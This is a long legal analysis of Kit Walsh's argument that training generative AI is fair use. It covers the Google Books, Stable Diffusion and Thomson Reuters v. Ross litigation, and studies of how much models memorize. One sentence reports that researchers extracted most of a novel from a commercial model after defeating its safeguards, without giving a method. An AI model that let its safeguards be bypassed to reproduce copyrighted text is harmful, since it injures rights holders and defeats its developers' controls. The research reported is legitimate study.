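# Kit Walsh's argument that training generative AI is fair use

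## Fair use, the Google Books case and Kit Walsh's starting point

Developers train generative AI models, which produce text, images and other media, by copying very large numbers of existing works and running software over the copies to find patterns. Many of those works are under copyright, and developers have often copied them without asking. Whether that is legal in the United States depends largely on fair use, the rule in section 107 of the Copyright Act that allows some copying without permission. In 2023 Kit Walsh, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties nonprofit, argued that training is usually fair use.

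Walsh is EFF's Director of AI and Access-to-Knowledge Legal Projects. She made the argument in a legal analysis of AI image generators that EFF published in April 2023, and in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2023), which she submitted on October 30 in answer to the US Copyright Office's questions about AI.

Walsh starts from the purpose of the copying. Developers copy works to analyse them, and the model keeps observations about what many works have in common, such as that limes are green, cats have four legs and thrillers have certain plot twists. Copyright does not cover these observations. Walsh reasons that if a person may lawfully use a work in some way, the law must usually allow the steps that lead there, including making copies. She concludes that training is "likely to be a fair use in most circumstances". She allows two narrow exceptions, which she would leave to ordinary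 infringement law. A model may memorize an image that appears many times in its training data well enough to reproduce it, and a user may steer a model into imitating a particular work. She also accepts that AI may displace some demand at the low end of creative labour markets, but thinks that problem needs broader tools than copyright.

### What copyright protects, and the four factors

A copyright owner controls copying of the work and the making of derivative works based on it, such as translations or sequels. That control covers only expression, so anyone may use the facts, ideas and methods in a book. Lawyers call this the idea/expression distinction, and it is older than the present statute. In *Baker v. Selden* (1880), the Supreme Court let a competitor copy the forms that a bookkeeping system required, even though the book that introduced the system was under copyright. A later work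 infringes only if it takes enough of the earlier work's protected expression to be "substantially similar" to it.

Scanning a whole novel copies its expression, so a defendant who scanned one needs a fair use defense. The defendant has the burden of proving fair use, and the judge considers four factors.

The first factor is the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial. Since *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), in which the Supreme Court considered a rap group's parody of a ballad, the central question has been whether the use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or a different character from the original. Judge Pierre Leval had coined the phrase "transformative use" in a 1990 article, as the Association of Research Libraries (ARL) notes. A film version transforms a novel in the everyday sense, but it is still a derivative work that the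 novelist controls.

The second factor, the nature of the copied work, rarely decides a case. The third is how much the defendant took and how important that part was. In *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985), copying about 300 words was too much because they were the heart of the book. The fourth factor is the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value. The Supreme Court called this the most important factor in *Harper & Row*. The usual concern is market substitution, where people choose the new product instead of the original. A savage parody may destroy demand for a song without substituting for it, and copyright gives no remedy for that. Judges weigh the factors together rather than counting how many favor each side.

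### Authors Guild v. Google

*Authors Guild v. Google* is the fullest application of these rules to mass digital copying. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit decided it on October 16, 2015, in an opinion by Leval. Google had begun its Library Project in 2004. Major research libraries, including those of Michigan, Harvard and Oxford, submitted books from their collections, and Google scanned each book, extracted a machine-readable text and indexed it. It did this for more than 20 million books, most of them non-fiction and out of print, without the copyright owners' permission. Each library could download digital copies of the books it had supplied.

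Anyone could search the collection for free and learn which books contained a word and how often. Another tool, ngrams, charted how frequently words and phrases had appeared over the centuries. Users could also read "snippets", each normally an eighth of a page. Google showed at most three snippets per book for each search term, and repeating the search returned the same ones. It permanently blocked one snippet on every page and one whole page in ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks and books of short poems, where one snippet might be all a reader wanted.

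Authors sued Google in 2005. A proposed settlement would have paid rights holders and let Google use the scans much more widely, but the trial judge rejected it in 2011 as unfair to authors who had not taken part in the case. In 2013 the trial court ruled for Google on summary judgment, which means it decided the case without a trial because neither side genuinely disputed the relevant facts. The Second Circuit affirmed the ruling.

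On the first factor, Leval found the search function highly transformative because it gave people information about books that they could not get otherwise. Snippets furthered that purpose. For example, a searcher interested in relativity who finds 39 uses of "Einstein" in a book can skip it if the snippets show that Einstein is the author's cat. Google's profit motive did not outweigh this, since reviewers, historians and newspapers also make fair uses for money. The second factor barely mattered. The plaintiffs' books were factual, but the court did not count that in Google's favor and thought fiction would have made no difference.

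On the third factor, the court held that Google needed to copy every book in full, because a search over part of a text cannot reliably report whether a word appears in it. The court looked instead at how much the public could see. Researchers paid by the plaintiffs' lawyers ran searches for weeks and never recovered as much as 16% of a book, and what they did recover was mostly scattered fragments. Leval added that a coherent block of 16% would have raised a very different question.

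The court's analysis of the fourth factor contains the passage that matters most for later arguments about AI. The court accepted that authors would lose some sales because of snippets, but gave two reasons why this did not defeat fair use. First, the harm had to be significant, and disconnected fragments are a poor replacement for a book. Second, most of the lost sales would happen because snippets supplied material that no author owns. Leval imagined a student who searches for "Roosevelt polio" and finds a snippet from a 1981 biography that dates the attack to 1921. The student no longer needs the biography, so its author loses a reader. But the student wanted only the date, which copyright does not cover, and it made no difference that the date appeared within three lines of the biographer's prose.

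The authors also argued that Google had taken a licensing market from them. The court answered that the licences they cited let people read substantial parts of books, whereas Google supplied limited information about books, which authors have no exclusive right to supply. The authors petitioned the Supreme Court, objecting that the "transformative" test was overriding the other fair use factors and that Google had given libraries digital copies in exchange for access to their shelves. The Court declined to hear the case.

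The ruling helps Walsh's argument by establishing that a company may copy millions of entire works, for profit and without permission, and still win. But Leval approved the snippets only as Google then displayed them, and wrote that the authors' claim "would be strong" if Google had opened the digitized books to the public. He also treated the copying as justified because it supplied information about the originals, so someone who copies to make new, unrelated works needs to show a different justification.

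### Earlier cases on copying by machines

Part of that justification may come from *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the leading case on intermediate copying, which means making copies as a step toward a product that does not contain the copied expression. Accolade copied Sega's software to learn how to make games that would run on Sega's console, and the Ninth Circuit found this fair because Accolade was seeking functional elements that copyright does not protect. Although Accolade's games competed for Sega's customers, the court did not count this as market harm because the games contained none of Sega's protected expression. The same court reached a similar result in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000), where the new product was a rival gaming platform.

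The next cases concerned image search. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), a search engine had copied a photographer's pictures from the web and displayed them as thumbnails. The Ninth Circuit held that this was fair use because the thumbnails helped users find the originals and were too low in resolution to replace them. It applied the same reasoning in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) to the thumbnails that Google's image search made from a publisher's photographs.

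In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), the plagiarism detection service Turnitin had copied and stored whole student essays to compare new essays against them. The Fourth Circuit found that purpose unrelated to the essays' expressive content. The service might well reduce demand for second-hand essays, but it did not supply a substitute for them. *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014) involved many of the same scans as the Google case. HathiTrust, a repository formed by the libraries, let users search complete books but showed them none of the text. The Second Circuit held that a list of search results has a different purpose and meaning from a book.

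Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has drawn a general theory from cases of this kind. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Sag (2023) observed that courts have consistently allowed copying that is only a technical step and does not pass the author's expression on to anyone new. He calls this non-expressive use. In his theory, copyright protects an author's interest in conveying expression to the public, and a copy that only a machine reads does not harm that interest.

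Three of the factors then tend to favour fair use. The use is highly transformative under the first factor. Complete copying is reasonable under the third because it is a technical step in an analysis. Under the fourth, expression that never reaches the public cannot replace the original. Sag rejects the objection that owners lose the fee they could have charged for the copying itself. Every fair user could in theory have paid for a licence, so if the missing fee counted as harm, no use would be fair.

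Some defendants have lost because they went beyond non-expressive use. TVEyes recorded television broadcasts and made them searchable, much as Google Books did with books, but it also let customers watch and share ten-minute clips. In 2018 the Second Circuit ruled that offering the clips was not fair use because they could replace the broadcasts. Some uses that courts have found fair don't fit Sag's definition neatly either. A thumbnail still shows the viewer a picture, and Sag counts only Google's scanning and indexing as non-expressive. He says the snippets passed under ordinary transformative-use analysis.

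"Non-expressive use" is a scholar's label that does not appear in section 107, and Sag does not treat it as a guarantee of fair use. He told the Senate that training on copyrighted works is usually fair use because it is non-expressive, a classification that the Stable Diffusion suits would put in dispute. But he said this depends on the model's output. If ordinary and foreseeable use produces infringing copies, he sees no obvious fair use rationale, except perhaps for non-commercial research. He also thought a court might ask whether the developer had lawful access to the works. Walsh's position is close to his, though she puts less weight on lawful access.

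### Google v. Oracle and Warhol

Two Supreme Court decisions shape the newer disputes. *Google v. Oracle* (2021) concerned roughly 11,500 lines of code that Google had copied from Java, Oracle's programming platform, into Android, Google's phone operating system. Google did this so that programmers could write apps with commands they already knew. The Court assumed that copyright covered the lines and held, six to two, that the copying was fair use. Unusually, it began with the second factor, finding that the code was functional, bound up with uncopyrightable ideas and further from the core of copyright than most programs. It also found the use transformative because Google had taken what it needed to build a new platform on which other people could create.

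*Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, decided in May 2023, made the first factor harder for defendants to win. Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and in 2016 his foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher. The Court considered only the first factor and only that licence. It ruled for Goldsmith, seven to two, because her photograph and Warhol's picture served substantially the same purpose, as portraits of Prince for magazine stories about Prince, and the licence was commercial. A new style or meaning was not enough for the foundation to win on that factor. Judges must now consider how much the purposes differ and weigh that against considerations such as commercialism. The judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* later applied that test against an AI developer.

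### The cases Walsh cites

Walsh names very few of these decisions. In her April analysis for EFF, which she wrote a month before *Warhol*, she appeals to search engines and reverse engineering but cites no case on either. In a public notice of August 30, 2023, the Copyright Office asked when training would be fair use and invited discussion of relevant case law. Walsh's answer to that question, filed in October, cites no cases.

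The Office also asked how to assess the purpose of training in light of both *Google v. Oracle* and *Warhol*. Walsh relied on the first and did not mention the second. She wrote in EFF's filing that, under *Google v. Oracle*, a use that helps people create new works is more likely to be fair, and that people can use a model, like Google's platform, to express whatever they want. This is a reasonable reading, but much of the Court's opinion depended on code being functional, and an illustration or a novel is much closer to the core of copyright. The filing also doesn't explain how *Warhol* applies when a model's pictures are sold to the same magazines as the pictures it was trained on. Walsh's general answer is that the copying in training has a different purpose from the works because it generates observations about them. She addresses the remaining factors briefly, arguing that the volume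 of training material does not affect the analysis and that the only market that counts is the one for the particular work allegedly infringed.

She also cites *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984), the videocassette recorder case, to argue that a model's developer should seldom be liable for what users do, because the technology has substantial non-infringing uses. She does not cite it on fair use. The filing cites only two other decisions, both on the right of publicity, which concerns commercial use of a person's identity.

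*Authors Guild v. Google* appears in neither document. Two other EFF lawyers, Corynne McSherry and Victoria Noble, cite it in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026), a filing by outsiders to a suit over the training of the Mosaic language models. They group it with *Kelly*, *Perfect 10* and *iParadigms* as a case about non-expressive use. Drawing on its passage on lost sales, they argue that if an author cannot complain of readers lost to an unprotected fact, she cannot complain of readers lost to new novels that copy none of her protected expression. The principle supports their argument, but the Second Circuit was considering a date in a three-line snippet, not a machine that could write competing books.

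## The Stable Diffusion suits and Walsh's analysis of each copying step

In early 2023, three artists sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, and a photo agency sued it separately. Walsh (2023) responded to both suits that April in *How We Think About Copyright and AI Art*, an analysis for EFF. She divided the technology into three steps (downloading images, storing information about them and producing new ones) and asked whether anyone had infringed copyright at each step.

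Sarah Andersen and two other visual artists filed a proposed class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, they alleged that the companies had trained on billions of images scraped from the internet without permission, and had infringed their copyrights through works generated "in the style" of the artists. Walsh focuses on a broader theory in their complaint, that Stable Diffusion holds compressed copies of its training images and is itself an infringing derivative work.

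Getty Images, which licenses stock photographs, sued Stability AI in Delaware in February. It too objected to the copying for training, but it also alleged that the generator sometimes produced pictures very similar to its own. Some of them carried a distorted Getty watermark. Walsh wrote that Getty gave no example in which anything other than the watermark was similar. But Getty had printed one of its soccer photographs beside a generated image with a similar composition. The players in the generated image were so deformed, however, that a court might well not find the two substantially similar.

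### Downloading the images

Stability AI worked from LAION-5B, a public list of web addresses for images, each with a short caption. According to the law professor Robert Brauneis, the company downloaded each image and trained the model on the image and its caption together. His *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines* (2024) is also one of the more thorough critiques of the view that Walsh defends.

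Downloading makes complete copies. Walsh thinks it is very likely fair use because it is intermediate copying for analysis, like the copying behind a search engine, and leads to new images that do not infringe. *Sega v. Accolade* partly supports her. Brauneis notes that the Ninth Circuit rejected Accolade's broader argument that intermediate copying never infringes unless the end product is substantially similar to the original. Accolade won only because it sought unprotected elements, so whether Stability AI can use the same defense depends on what it took from the images.

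### What the model stores

During training, software adds random noise to an image and adjusts the model's numerical values, called weights, so that the model gets better at using the caption to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the trained model starts from noise and removes it in stages, guided by the user's prompt.

The artists called this a form of compression. Walsh replied in her analysis for EFF that the model is far too small for that. It takes up four gigabytes, and she puts the training set at more than five billion images:

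4,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 5,000,000,000 images = 0.8 bytes per image

That is about six bits, and even a tiny image file contains thousands of bytes, so the model cannot hold a copy of every image. Stability AI's documentation refers to LAION-5B "and subsets thereof", but even if the company had used only one billion images, the average would still be four bytes per image.

An average cannot rule out a few stored copies, though. If one percent of the four gigabytes held pictures of 100 kilobytes each, the model would contain 400 complete pictures, and the average would still be 0.8 bytes. Walsh recognises this and leaves open, at this stage, whether the model stores a copy of *any* image.

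The same calculation gives an even smaller figure for a language model. Meta says its Llama 3.1 70B model has 70 billion parameters (weights) and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At two bytes per parameter, the model occupies 140 gigabytes, or less than a hundredth of a byte per token. A 100,000-token novel's share would be about 930 bytes, enough for roughly 150 words of plain text.

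Even if the model does not store copies, the artists could still argue that it is a derivative work based on their images. Walsh gives three reasons why it probably is not:

- A derivative work infringes only if it is substantially similar to the original. Walsh compares the model to a 10-line summary of a 15,000-line epic, which is not similar enough.
- Much of what the model stores is free for anyone to use. That includes creative devices common to a whole genre, such as wavy lines that show something shaking, as well as plain facts.
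- The protected expression that the model takes from any one image may be "de minimis", meaning too little to infringe.

These are good reasons to think that the model is not a derivative work of an ordinary image, one among billions, but they do not apply to an image that the model has memorized. Under the Copyright Act, an object is a copy if people can perceive the work in it with the help of a machine, so the weights can count as a copy even if nobody can see a picture by looking at them. The de minimis argument also applies only to the finished model, since Stability AI copied each image in full when downloading it.

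Walsh argues that even if a court held that the model is a derivative work, making it would still probably be fair use, because the model consists of original analysis comparing the images with one another and people use it to create new works. She developed this into the first-factor argument of her October filing for EFF, which relies on *Google v. Oracle* and leaves out *Warhol*. She calls a model "a collection of information about what has been expressed" in that filing.

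### Whether training uses protected expression

In the filing, Walsh also makes the stronger claim that current models necessarily pick out the elements least likely to be original, because they identify what many works have in common. OpenAI similarly told the Copyright Office that a model trained on many images labelled "cup" learns what makes a thing a cup.

Brauneis searched LAION-5B for "cup" to see what such a model would learn from. The results included an impressionist oil painting of a cup of tea, a digital picture titled "Coffee Dragon" and a surrealist sketch of a castle in a teacup, and the captions named the artists. Captions in a related dataset, LAION-400M, describe colors, textures and schools of art such as cubism, and name thousands of artists, many of them alive. Their most frequent word, apart from articles and prepositions, is "stock", as in stock images. A developer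 who only wanted facts about cups would keep the ordinary photographs and discard the rest. Brauneis argues that developers keep the stylised pictures because they want to sell a tool that can make such pictures.

This is the main objection to calling training a non-expressive use. Brauneis thinks people have missed it because they use "expression" in three senses: an author's individual creative choices, such as a palette or a rhyme scheme; a combination of choices rich enough that copying it would infringe; and the feeling that a work produces in its audience. Training plainly uses creative choices. It seldom leads to outputs that copy an infringing combination of them, but the same is true of human authors who learn from other people's books and pictures, and they usually pay for those works, directly or indirectly. The computer differs only in that it feels nothing, and Brauneis sees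 no reason to favor it for that, because copyright protects the value of works for learning as well as for enjoyment.

In the filing, Walsh allows that models may learn some protected material, but says that creative elements are neither the only nor the main thing they learn. Her more important argument is that nobody owns a style. Artists may copy the way a favorite illustrator draws eyes if the resulting picture is not substantially similar to the illustrator's work, and she thinks the same rule should protect image generators. She adds that a model's imitation of an artist is based partly on pictures by other people who were already imitating that artist.

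That answers the complaint that a generated picture looks like an artist's work, but it is a weaker defense of the copying done to train the model. Being free to paint in another artist's style does not give a student the right to copy every picture that artist has made. Brauneis also doubts that training is equivalent to reading or looking, because the law leaves those activities free on the assumption that human limits apply, and training exceeds those limits. If Brauneis is right about what models learn, Walsh can still argue for fair use, but not on the ground that developers wanted only what copyright leaves unprotected.

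Sag also regards training as generally non-expressive, but he rejects a simple analogy with *HathiTrust*. The scans in that case yielded only information about books, whereas a generative model produces new works and may sometimes reproduce old ones. Sag is concerned about memorization but sees no problem with new expression that does not infringe, because scholars who run statistics on a library also have to be able to write about the results.

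### How much models memorize

Walsh wrote in April 2023 that even a prompt designed to duplicate a training image had a "literally less than one in a million" chance of doing so. The figure fits an experiment that Nicholas Carlini and colleagues published that year. Brauneis reports that they made 175 million targeted attempts and produced 94 images nearly identical to training images. That is about one in 1.9 million.

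But this is the rate per attempt, and Walsh presents it as the chance for a given image. Carlini's team picked the 350,000 images that appeared most often in the training data, generated 500 pictures for each, and succeeded with about one in 3,700 of the images they tried. The rate for ordinary images would be much lower, because the team had chosen the likeliest candidates. Walsh could therefore still reasonably conclude that few owners had a claim of this kind against Stable Diffusion. She also wrote that a model could memorize an image only if the image appeared many times in the training data. That is usually right, but the same researchers extracted three images from Google's Imagen model that had each appeared only once.

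Counting near-identical pictures also misses copyrighted characters, which Sag considers a particular problem. A cartoon character may appear in thousands of different pictures, so a model can learn to draw it even if no picture appears twice. Removing duplicates, as Walsh recommends, would not prevent this.

Some language models have retained much more. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested models with publicly available weights on books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. They divided each book into short passages and calculated how likely a model was to continue a passage word for word. Llama 3.1 70B has room, on average, for about 150 words of a novel, but for 42% of the first Harry Potter book it had at least an even chance of reproducing a 50-token excerpt exactly. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.13%. The researchers concluded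 that even the largest models had not memorized most books.

In January 2026 Ahmed Ahmed and colleagues reported similar tests on commercial models, whose developers try to block such copying. They recovered 77% of the same Harry Potter book, nearly word for word, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from xAI's Grok 3. They got 96% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after defeating its safeguards, but only 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

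These results are consistent with Walsh's explanation that repetition causes memorization, since people quote and repost Harry Potter constantly. They also expose a weakness in her reassurance that memorization is rare, because the works people repeat most often are likely to be the famous and valuable ones, whose owners can best afford to sue. A court will ask what happened to the specific work in the case, so what happened to the average book is irrelevant.

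### Who is liable for an infringing output

Walsh would hold the user liable, not the developer, when someone deliberately steers a generator into reproducing a work. She argues that the user did the copying, and may have done it with a model that never trained on the work. She would excuse a user who produces an infringing picture by accident, because that person was not trying to copy anything and had no way of knowing.

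Walsh is less clear about who should be liable when an innocent request produces a memorized photograph. She would not blame the user, and she thinks developers should very rarely be liable for what users do (secondary liability). The remaining possibility is that the developer is liable for its own copying. Walsh says the strongest suit against an image generator would come from the owner of a picture it had reproduced, but she doesn't explain on what basis the developer would be liable.

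The Supreme Court has since moved in her direction on secondary liability. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided in March 2026, it limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney has relied on the ruling to try to narrow a suit by Disney, Warner Bros. and NBCUniversal. The studios answered in August that the decision still allows claims against a company that intentionally promotes infringement, according to Law360's *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*. A limit on secondary liability does not help a developer with claims about copies it made itself, whether in downloading the works or in the model.

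### Where the suits stand

No court has yet decided whether training Stable Diffusion was fair use. In the artists' case, Judge William Orrick issued a first ruling in October 2023. He let the claim about copying for training go ahead but doubted that every output was automatically an infringing derivative work, as the law firm Fenwick explains in *Artist’s Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*. His first reaction on the outputs was close to Walsh's.

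The artists amended their complaint, and in August 2024 Orrick allowed two theories that Walsh had argued against. One is that the model is itself an infringing copy, and the other is that distributing the model amounts to distributing the artists' works. Orrick found both plausible, which means only that the artists may try to prove them. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, he said both theories depend on whether the model contains the works in some form, and he left that question for summary judgment.

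Orrick postponed that stage twice in 2026. He will now hear the motions for summary judgment and class certification on September 29, 2027, and has set no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). The copyright claims continue against all four defendants, who now include the AI company Runway.

Getty refiled its US suit in California in August 2025. In April 2026 Judge Trina Thompson allowed most of it to proceed, including the claim that Stability AI copied more than 12 million photographs, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026). For now, she dismissed a claim about the watermarks because Getty had not alleged that Stability AI meant to conceal or assist infringement. She wrote that Getty seemed to concede that distorted watermarks were by-products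 of memorization or of overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely. The litigation blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World quoted her order in *Getty Images mostly wins surviving motion to dismiss claims* (2026). In November 2025 Thompson had scheduled a jury trial for January 2028.

Getty has also sued in Britain, where the High Court dismissed its copyright claim on November 4, 2025. Getty had already dropped its challenge to the training itself because it had no evidence that Stability AI had trained the model in the UK. It argued instead that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The judge disagreed, writing that the model's weights "do not store an infringing copy", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin (2025).

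The judge did not have to resolve a dispute about storage to make this finding, which appears to support Walsh's account. Both sides had agreed that the weights hold no visual information from the training images, according to Paul, Weiss' summary, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*. Getty's appeal, which was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, concerns whether something can be an "infringing copy" under British law without containing a copy.

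## Thomson Reuters v. Ross: training a competing legal search tool

On September 29, 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled that Ross Intelligence, a legal research start-up, had infringed copyright by training its search engine on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. It was the first federal appeals court to decide whether training an AI system was fair use. Ross lost even though its tool generated no text and showed users no text that Thomson Reuters owned. In that respect, the tool fits Walsh's argument better than an image generator does.

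### How headnotes became training data

Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, set out the facts for the Third Circuit. Westlaw publishes judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and material that its editors write. Headnotes appear above each opinion and briefly summarize its points of law, and clicking on one takes the reader to the matching passage. Following detailed guidelines, the editors generally keep to the court's language and try to stay under 800 characters, but a headnote must also make sense to someone who has not read the opinion.

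Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded Ross after entering an IBM competition. They wanted to let lawyers ask questions in plain language instead of searching by keyword. Their software needed examples to learn what a good answer looked like. Thomson Reuters says it refused to license its content to Ross, according to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide*. Ross then hired LegalEase Solutions, which wrote about 25,000 memos for it.

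Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. They based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes. For example, a headnote might state that a landlord who knowingly accepts rent after a breach of the lease gives up the right to evict for that breach. The drafter would turn this into a question about whether accepting rent has that effect. The passage labelled "great" was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross therefore got the wording of these questions from Thomson Reuters, and often its editors' judgment about which passages answered them.

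Ross converted the memos into a form that its software could read, and the software learned from them which kinds of passage answer which kinds of question well. When a lawyer typed in a question, the tool searched about ten million opinions and returned extracts. As Montgomery-Reeves noted, the tool was not generative AI, because it could only return text that judges had already written.

Ross openly sought Westlaw's customers. It ran advertisements comparing the two services, and some law firms switched to Ross. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross shut down in early 2021.

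The rulings cover only some of the copying. Thomson Reuters asked for judgment on 2,830 headnotes because Ross's own expert had said that the matching memo questions closely resembled the headnotes and differed significantly from the opinions. The trial judge compared the texts himself and found that no reasonable juror could doubt that 2,243 of the headnotes had been copied.

### Why Judge Bibas changed his mind

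Stephanos Bibas, a Third Circuit judge temporarily hearing cases in the District of Delaware, was the trial judge. In September 2023 he ruled on five motions for summary judgment in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), and largely refused to decide the case without a trial.

Bibas thought fair use depended largely on what the software had done with the headnotes. The copying was a transformative intermediate step, as in *Sega v. Accolade*, if the software had only analyzed patterns in their language to find passages in opinions, but not if Ross had used the headnotes to reproduce the editors' creative drafting. He left that question to a jury, along with the effect on the market and whether the public benefits when developers train AI on copyrighted material. The first possibility is very close to Walsh's theory of training. EFF's comments to the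 Copyright Office, which she submitted a month later, did not mention the ruling.

While preparing for a trial in August 2024, Bibas studied the material again and concluded that his earlier ruling "had not gone far enough". He postponed the trial and asked for new briefs. On February 11, 2025, he ruled that Ross had infringed the 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them was not fair use. This was the first US court decision on fair use in AI training, according to the law firm Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*.

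Bibas found that the first factor favored Thomson Reuters because Ross's use was commercial and not transformative. Both companies used the headnotes to help lawyers find relevant cases. Ross objected that the headnotes did not appear in its product, because it had turned them into numerical data about how legal words relate to one another. Bibas accepted that description but did not think the conversion changed the purpose.

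He held that the intermediate-copying cases did not help Ross, for two reasons. Those cases concerned computer code, which is functional in a way that prose is not, and the defendants had needed to copy the code to reach the unprotected ideas inside it. Ross had no such need, because the opinions were free to everyone and its contractors could have written questions directly from them, though at greater cost.

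The argument about need is more serious for Walsh. She treats copying for analysis as usually lawful, whatever the work, whereas Bibas asked whether Ross had to copy these particular works to reach something that nobody owned. The developer of an image generator could answer that it cannot learn how artists depict the world without copying pictures. But it would have more trouble showing that it needed any particular artist's pictures, especially if others were available under licence.

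The second and third factors favored Ross. Bibas thought the headnotes were original but "far from the most creative works", though he gave the second factor little weight. On the third factor, the amount taken, he followed the Google Books court in looking at how much of the headnotes had reached the public, and found that none had.

Bibas decided the fourth factor, which he considered the most important, for Thomson Reuters. Ross had set out to build a substitute for Westlaw. He also found that the copying could harm a potential market for headnotes as AI training data, whether or not Thomson Reuters had ever sold them for that purpose. Ross had the burden of disproving these harms but did not. The first and fourth factors together outweighed the other two. Bibas added that he was considering only non-generative AI.

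### Whether a headnote is original

Bibas allowed Ross to appeal immediately on whether the Westlaw material was original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair. In September 2025, Victoria Noble, the EFF lawyer who later co-wrote the Mosaic brief, supported Ross in an amicus brief for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), two library associations and three other organizations. Noble alone signed the brief, and Walsh's name does not appear in it.

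Noble mainly argues that Thomson Reuters has little or nothing to own. Anyone may copy judicial opinions, and a headnote usually repeats a court's holding with small changes. Her example is a Westlaw headnote for *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 decision on libel and the press. The headnote differs by only four words from the opinion's famous sentence about "uninhibited, robust, and wide-open" debate. Choosing that sentence also took little judgment, since 1,117 cases on Westlaw have cited it and Lexis, a rival service, chose the same language for its own headnote.

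Walsh also relies on merger, the rule that copyright does not protect expression when there are few other ways to express an idea. She argues that if a company could own a close paraphrase of a court's holding, it could stop others from stating the law.

Bibas compared an editor choosing words from an opinion to a sculptor cutting a figure from marble, and held that even a headnote quoting an opinion word for word is original. Noble argues persuasively against that broad claim, but her example is less relevant to the 2,243 headnotes for which Ross was liable. Bibas selected those because the memo questions followed the headnotes and not the opinions. When a headnote differs from the judge's sentence by four words, it is hard to tell which one someone copied, so Noble's example was probably not among them. She acknowledges that she does not know whether it was, because the headnotes in the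 case are sealed.

On fair use, she argues that the second factor should have decided the case. In her view, any copyright in a headnote is "thin" because the editor's contribution is bound up with facts about the law, and Bibas was wrong to give the second factor less weight than the others. She cites *Google v. Oracle* for this point, while Walsh had relied on it for the first factor.

Walsh's central argument is that training is transformative, but Noble does not make that argument. Noble's reasoning would do little to help a company that trained on novels or paintings, both of which Walsh's is meant to cover. Both lawyers start from the principle that copyright must leave facts and ideas free. Noble applies it to the works that Ross copied, while Walsh applies it mainly to what a model learns from the works it is trained on. Noble's approach was more cautious in a case about legal summaries,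 but it left others to argue the broader theory.

The Third Circuit rejected Noble's position on both questions. It held that the headnotes are copyrightable because the undisputed evidence showed a "creative spark" in Thomson Reuters's material. It did not decide whether the Key Number System, Westlaw's index of legal topics, is also copyrightable, because Ross had never disputed that in its briefs. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Dave Hansen of Authors Alliance, which represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, criticised the decision on originality and wrote that the court had got the merger doctrine wrong.

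### The Third Circuit on fair use

Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Her main reason for rejecting fair use was that Ross "aspired to be a direct competitor" by using the material "for a highly similar purpose". The panel considered the use only minimally transformative, according to Paktechstan's *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (2026).

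In her account, Thomson Reuters had itself used headnotes to train WestSearch Plus, an AI search function in Westlaw. This makes the two purposes look even closer, because Ross was doing something with the headnotes that their owner also did, for the same customers.

*US Third Circuit zeroes in on fair use, not copyrightability* (Ritti and Whitford, 2026) reported that the judges spent much of the June hearing on whether Ross had built a market substitute and whether its use was transformative.

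Ross had some reason to hope for a better result, because the same court had recently favored another company that competed with a copyright owner. ASTM, the plaintiff in *American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, publishes technical standards that legislatures and agencies frequently incorporate into law. UpCodes had put such standards online, and on April 7 the court sided with it on fair use, in an opinion by Judge L. Felipe Restrepo (2026). Later that month the Third Circuit (2026) ordered Thomson Reuters and Ross to explain how *UpCodes* affected their case.

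The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, had strongly criticised the earlier decision. In *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications*, it objected that UpCodes had copied the standards word for word and become ASTM's direct competitor. The court had nevertheless called the commercial benefit "tangential" to the copying and the fourth factor "equivocal". The Alliance argued that *Warhol* required the judges to give the commercial nature of the use more weight when the copier was not commenting on the original.

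But the two defendants had copied very different things. People have to obey a standard once a legislature adopts it, so UpCodes could argue that it was telling the public what the law required. Headnotes have no legal force, and Ross already had the law itself, in ten million opinions. It copied Thomson Reuters's guide to finding things in those opinions. If both decisions are right, competing with the owner does not automatically defeat fair use in the Third Circuit, but a competitor who copies needs a purpose that the owner's product does not already serve.

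Ross asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", as quoted in Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*. The court refused on December 2, 2026, and Paktechstan reported that Ross will ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

### The market for training licences

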